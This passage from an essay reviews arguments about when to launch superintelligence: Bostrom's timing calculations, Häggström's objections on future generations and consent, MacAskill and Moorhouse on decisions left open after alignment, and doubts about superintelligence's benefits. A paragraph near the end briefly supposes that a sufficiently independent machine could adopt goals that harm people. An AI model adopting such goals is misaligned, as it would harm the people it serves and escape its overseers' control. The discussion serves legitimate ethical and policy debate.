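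Bostrom thinks researchers will learn most about safety once they can examine the finished system. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop it quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely. He warns that a badly designed pause could push the work into secret or military projects, or become permanent. He also says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

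The best launch date also differs between people. An 85-year-old with heart failure may have little to lose from an early launch, while a healthy 20-year-old has time to wait for a safer one. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier date, because the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain.

Medical progress without superintelligence would make building it less urgent. Bostrom says that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years anyway, it might make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years, when the risk would be much smaller. The case for hurrying therefore depends on superintelligence extending life dramatically and on nothing less dangerous doing so first.

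Many people would also reject Bostrom's assumption that every year of life has equal value. He acknowledges that few would toss a coin for twice their remaining life or immediate death, even with a small bonus for playing. When he gives later years less value, people should usually wait somewhat longer, but his general conclusion still holds.

### Future generations and consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out everyone who has not yet been born. Many people care what happens after their own deaths, and extinction would prevent all later generations from existing. Bostrom's earlier work gave these generations great importance, but his new paper explicitly sets them aside for later. Häggström does not think this is enough, because policymakers may use the conclusion without the restriction.

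Counting future generations would make people much more cautious about launching a superintelligence, but not necessarily willing to wait forever. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk of a launch against the risk that another catastrophe happens first. By Bostrom's account of this model, the best time to launch is when the yearly percentage increase in the chance of a safe launch equals the yearly chance of another catastrophe. If that yearly chance is 0.1% and a launch is already 95% likely to be safe, it is worth waiting while each further year of research adds about 0.1 percentage points or more to the 95%. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He adds that selfish people who want to survive should accept even more risk.

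Häggström's other main objection is that Bostrom says nothing about consent. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) begins with a passenger in a taxi with two close relatives. A bridge is starting to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap. This would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, so any sensible passenger would refuse. The example is a little unfair to Bostrom, who is weighing the risk against centuries of life rather than five minutes, but it is relevant to consent because the driver asks the passenger before taking the risk.

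Bostrom's comparison with surgery has the same gap. A heart patient decides whether to have the operation, but a company that launched a superintelligence would be deciding for everyone, including people who felt well. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban. He instead asks for the consent of a "solid majority of the world's population", and thinks most people would not accept even a fairly small risk of extinction in return for very long lives.

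A majority's refusal would also harm people who had no other hope of survival. A dying patient might reasonably ask why healthy strangers should decide, but no one can launch a superintelligence for the patient alone, so those strangers would be risking their own lives too. Future generations cannot consent, so even a unanimous vote would not settle whether the risk was fair to them. Consent is the stronger of Häggström's two objections because it applies even if one accepts all of Bostrom's calculations.

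### What alignment would leave undecided

Even if developers solved alignment, people would still have to decide what to do with the machines. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could bring a century of technological progress within a few years, and that people would have to quickly make a series of decisions that would be hard to reverse. They might have to deal with new weapons of mass destruction, governments that use AI to hold on to power, and a race to claim resources in space. They might also have to decide whether digital minds have rights.

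An aligned machine could make some of these problems worse. A dictator with an obedient army of machines would no longer depend on soldiers who might refuse to shoot. If digital minds can suffer, people might also create billions of them for ordinary office work before anyone had settled how to treat them. That could be the kind of wrong that Williams thinks each society fails to see.

People could ask the machines for advice, but MacAskill and Moorhouse do not think people can always leave these decisions to later AI. Some decisions would come before any machine was good enough to help, and by the time one was, a small group might already have taken control. At ten times the historical pace, the 13 days of the Cuban missile crisis would last about 31 hours, leaving leaders little time to think or consult anyone. Slower progress would give people more time, but they would still have to decide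 who directs the machines and for whose benefit.

### Whether the promised problems need a superintelligence

All these calculations assume that a superintelligence would deliver large benefits. A draft book chapter, *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, questions that assumption. It was prompted by claims that superintelligence will end poverty and fix the climate, and in particular by the suggestion that companies should build more data centres now, despite their energy use, because the resulting AI will solve climate change later.

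The chapter points out that animals have many kinds of intelligence, each suited to particular tasks, so a machine that is brilliant in some respects may lack the abilities a given problem requires. A machine with every possible ability might need so much time and computing power that its answer came too late, while a more limited machine might be quicker but miss the solution. A machine independent enough to find solutions that people cannot might also adopt goals that harm people.

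The chapter's doubts about AI's abilities rely mostly on systems from 2024 or earlier. According to the chapter, there is no good reason to assume that fluent language can lead to scientific creativity, but language models have since produced results that surprised leading mathematicians. This part of its case is now much weaker, although solving problems in mathematics is still quite different from reducing poverty.

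Its strongest argument is about cooperation. Climate change is hard to stop partly because many people and governments would have to act against their short-term interests. There may be no solution that works, is morally acceptable to everyone and arrives in time. People already know how to build wind turbines and insulate houses. A cleverer machine might design a better turbine, but it could not make a government buy one unless people gave it powers that many of them would find alarming. Bostrom is more hopeful, and suggests that a superintelligence could help countries coordinate and foresee the results of their decisions. Such advice would probably help, but governments have had good advice before and have not always followed it.

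Some health problems, such as poor sight in people who cannot get glasses, also need no new discovery. Alzheimer's disease has no known cure, so more intelligence could make a greater difference there, and the forecasts of rapid cures are more relevant. But AI systems much less powerful than a superintelligence might improve our understanding of Alzheimer's, and people could probably still switch those systems off.
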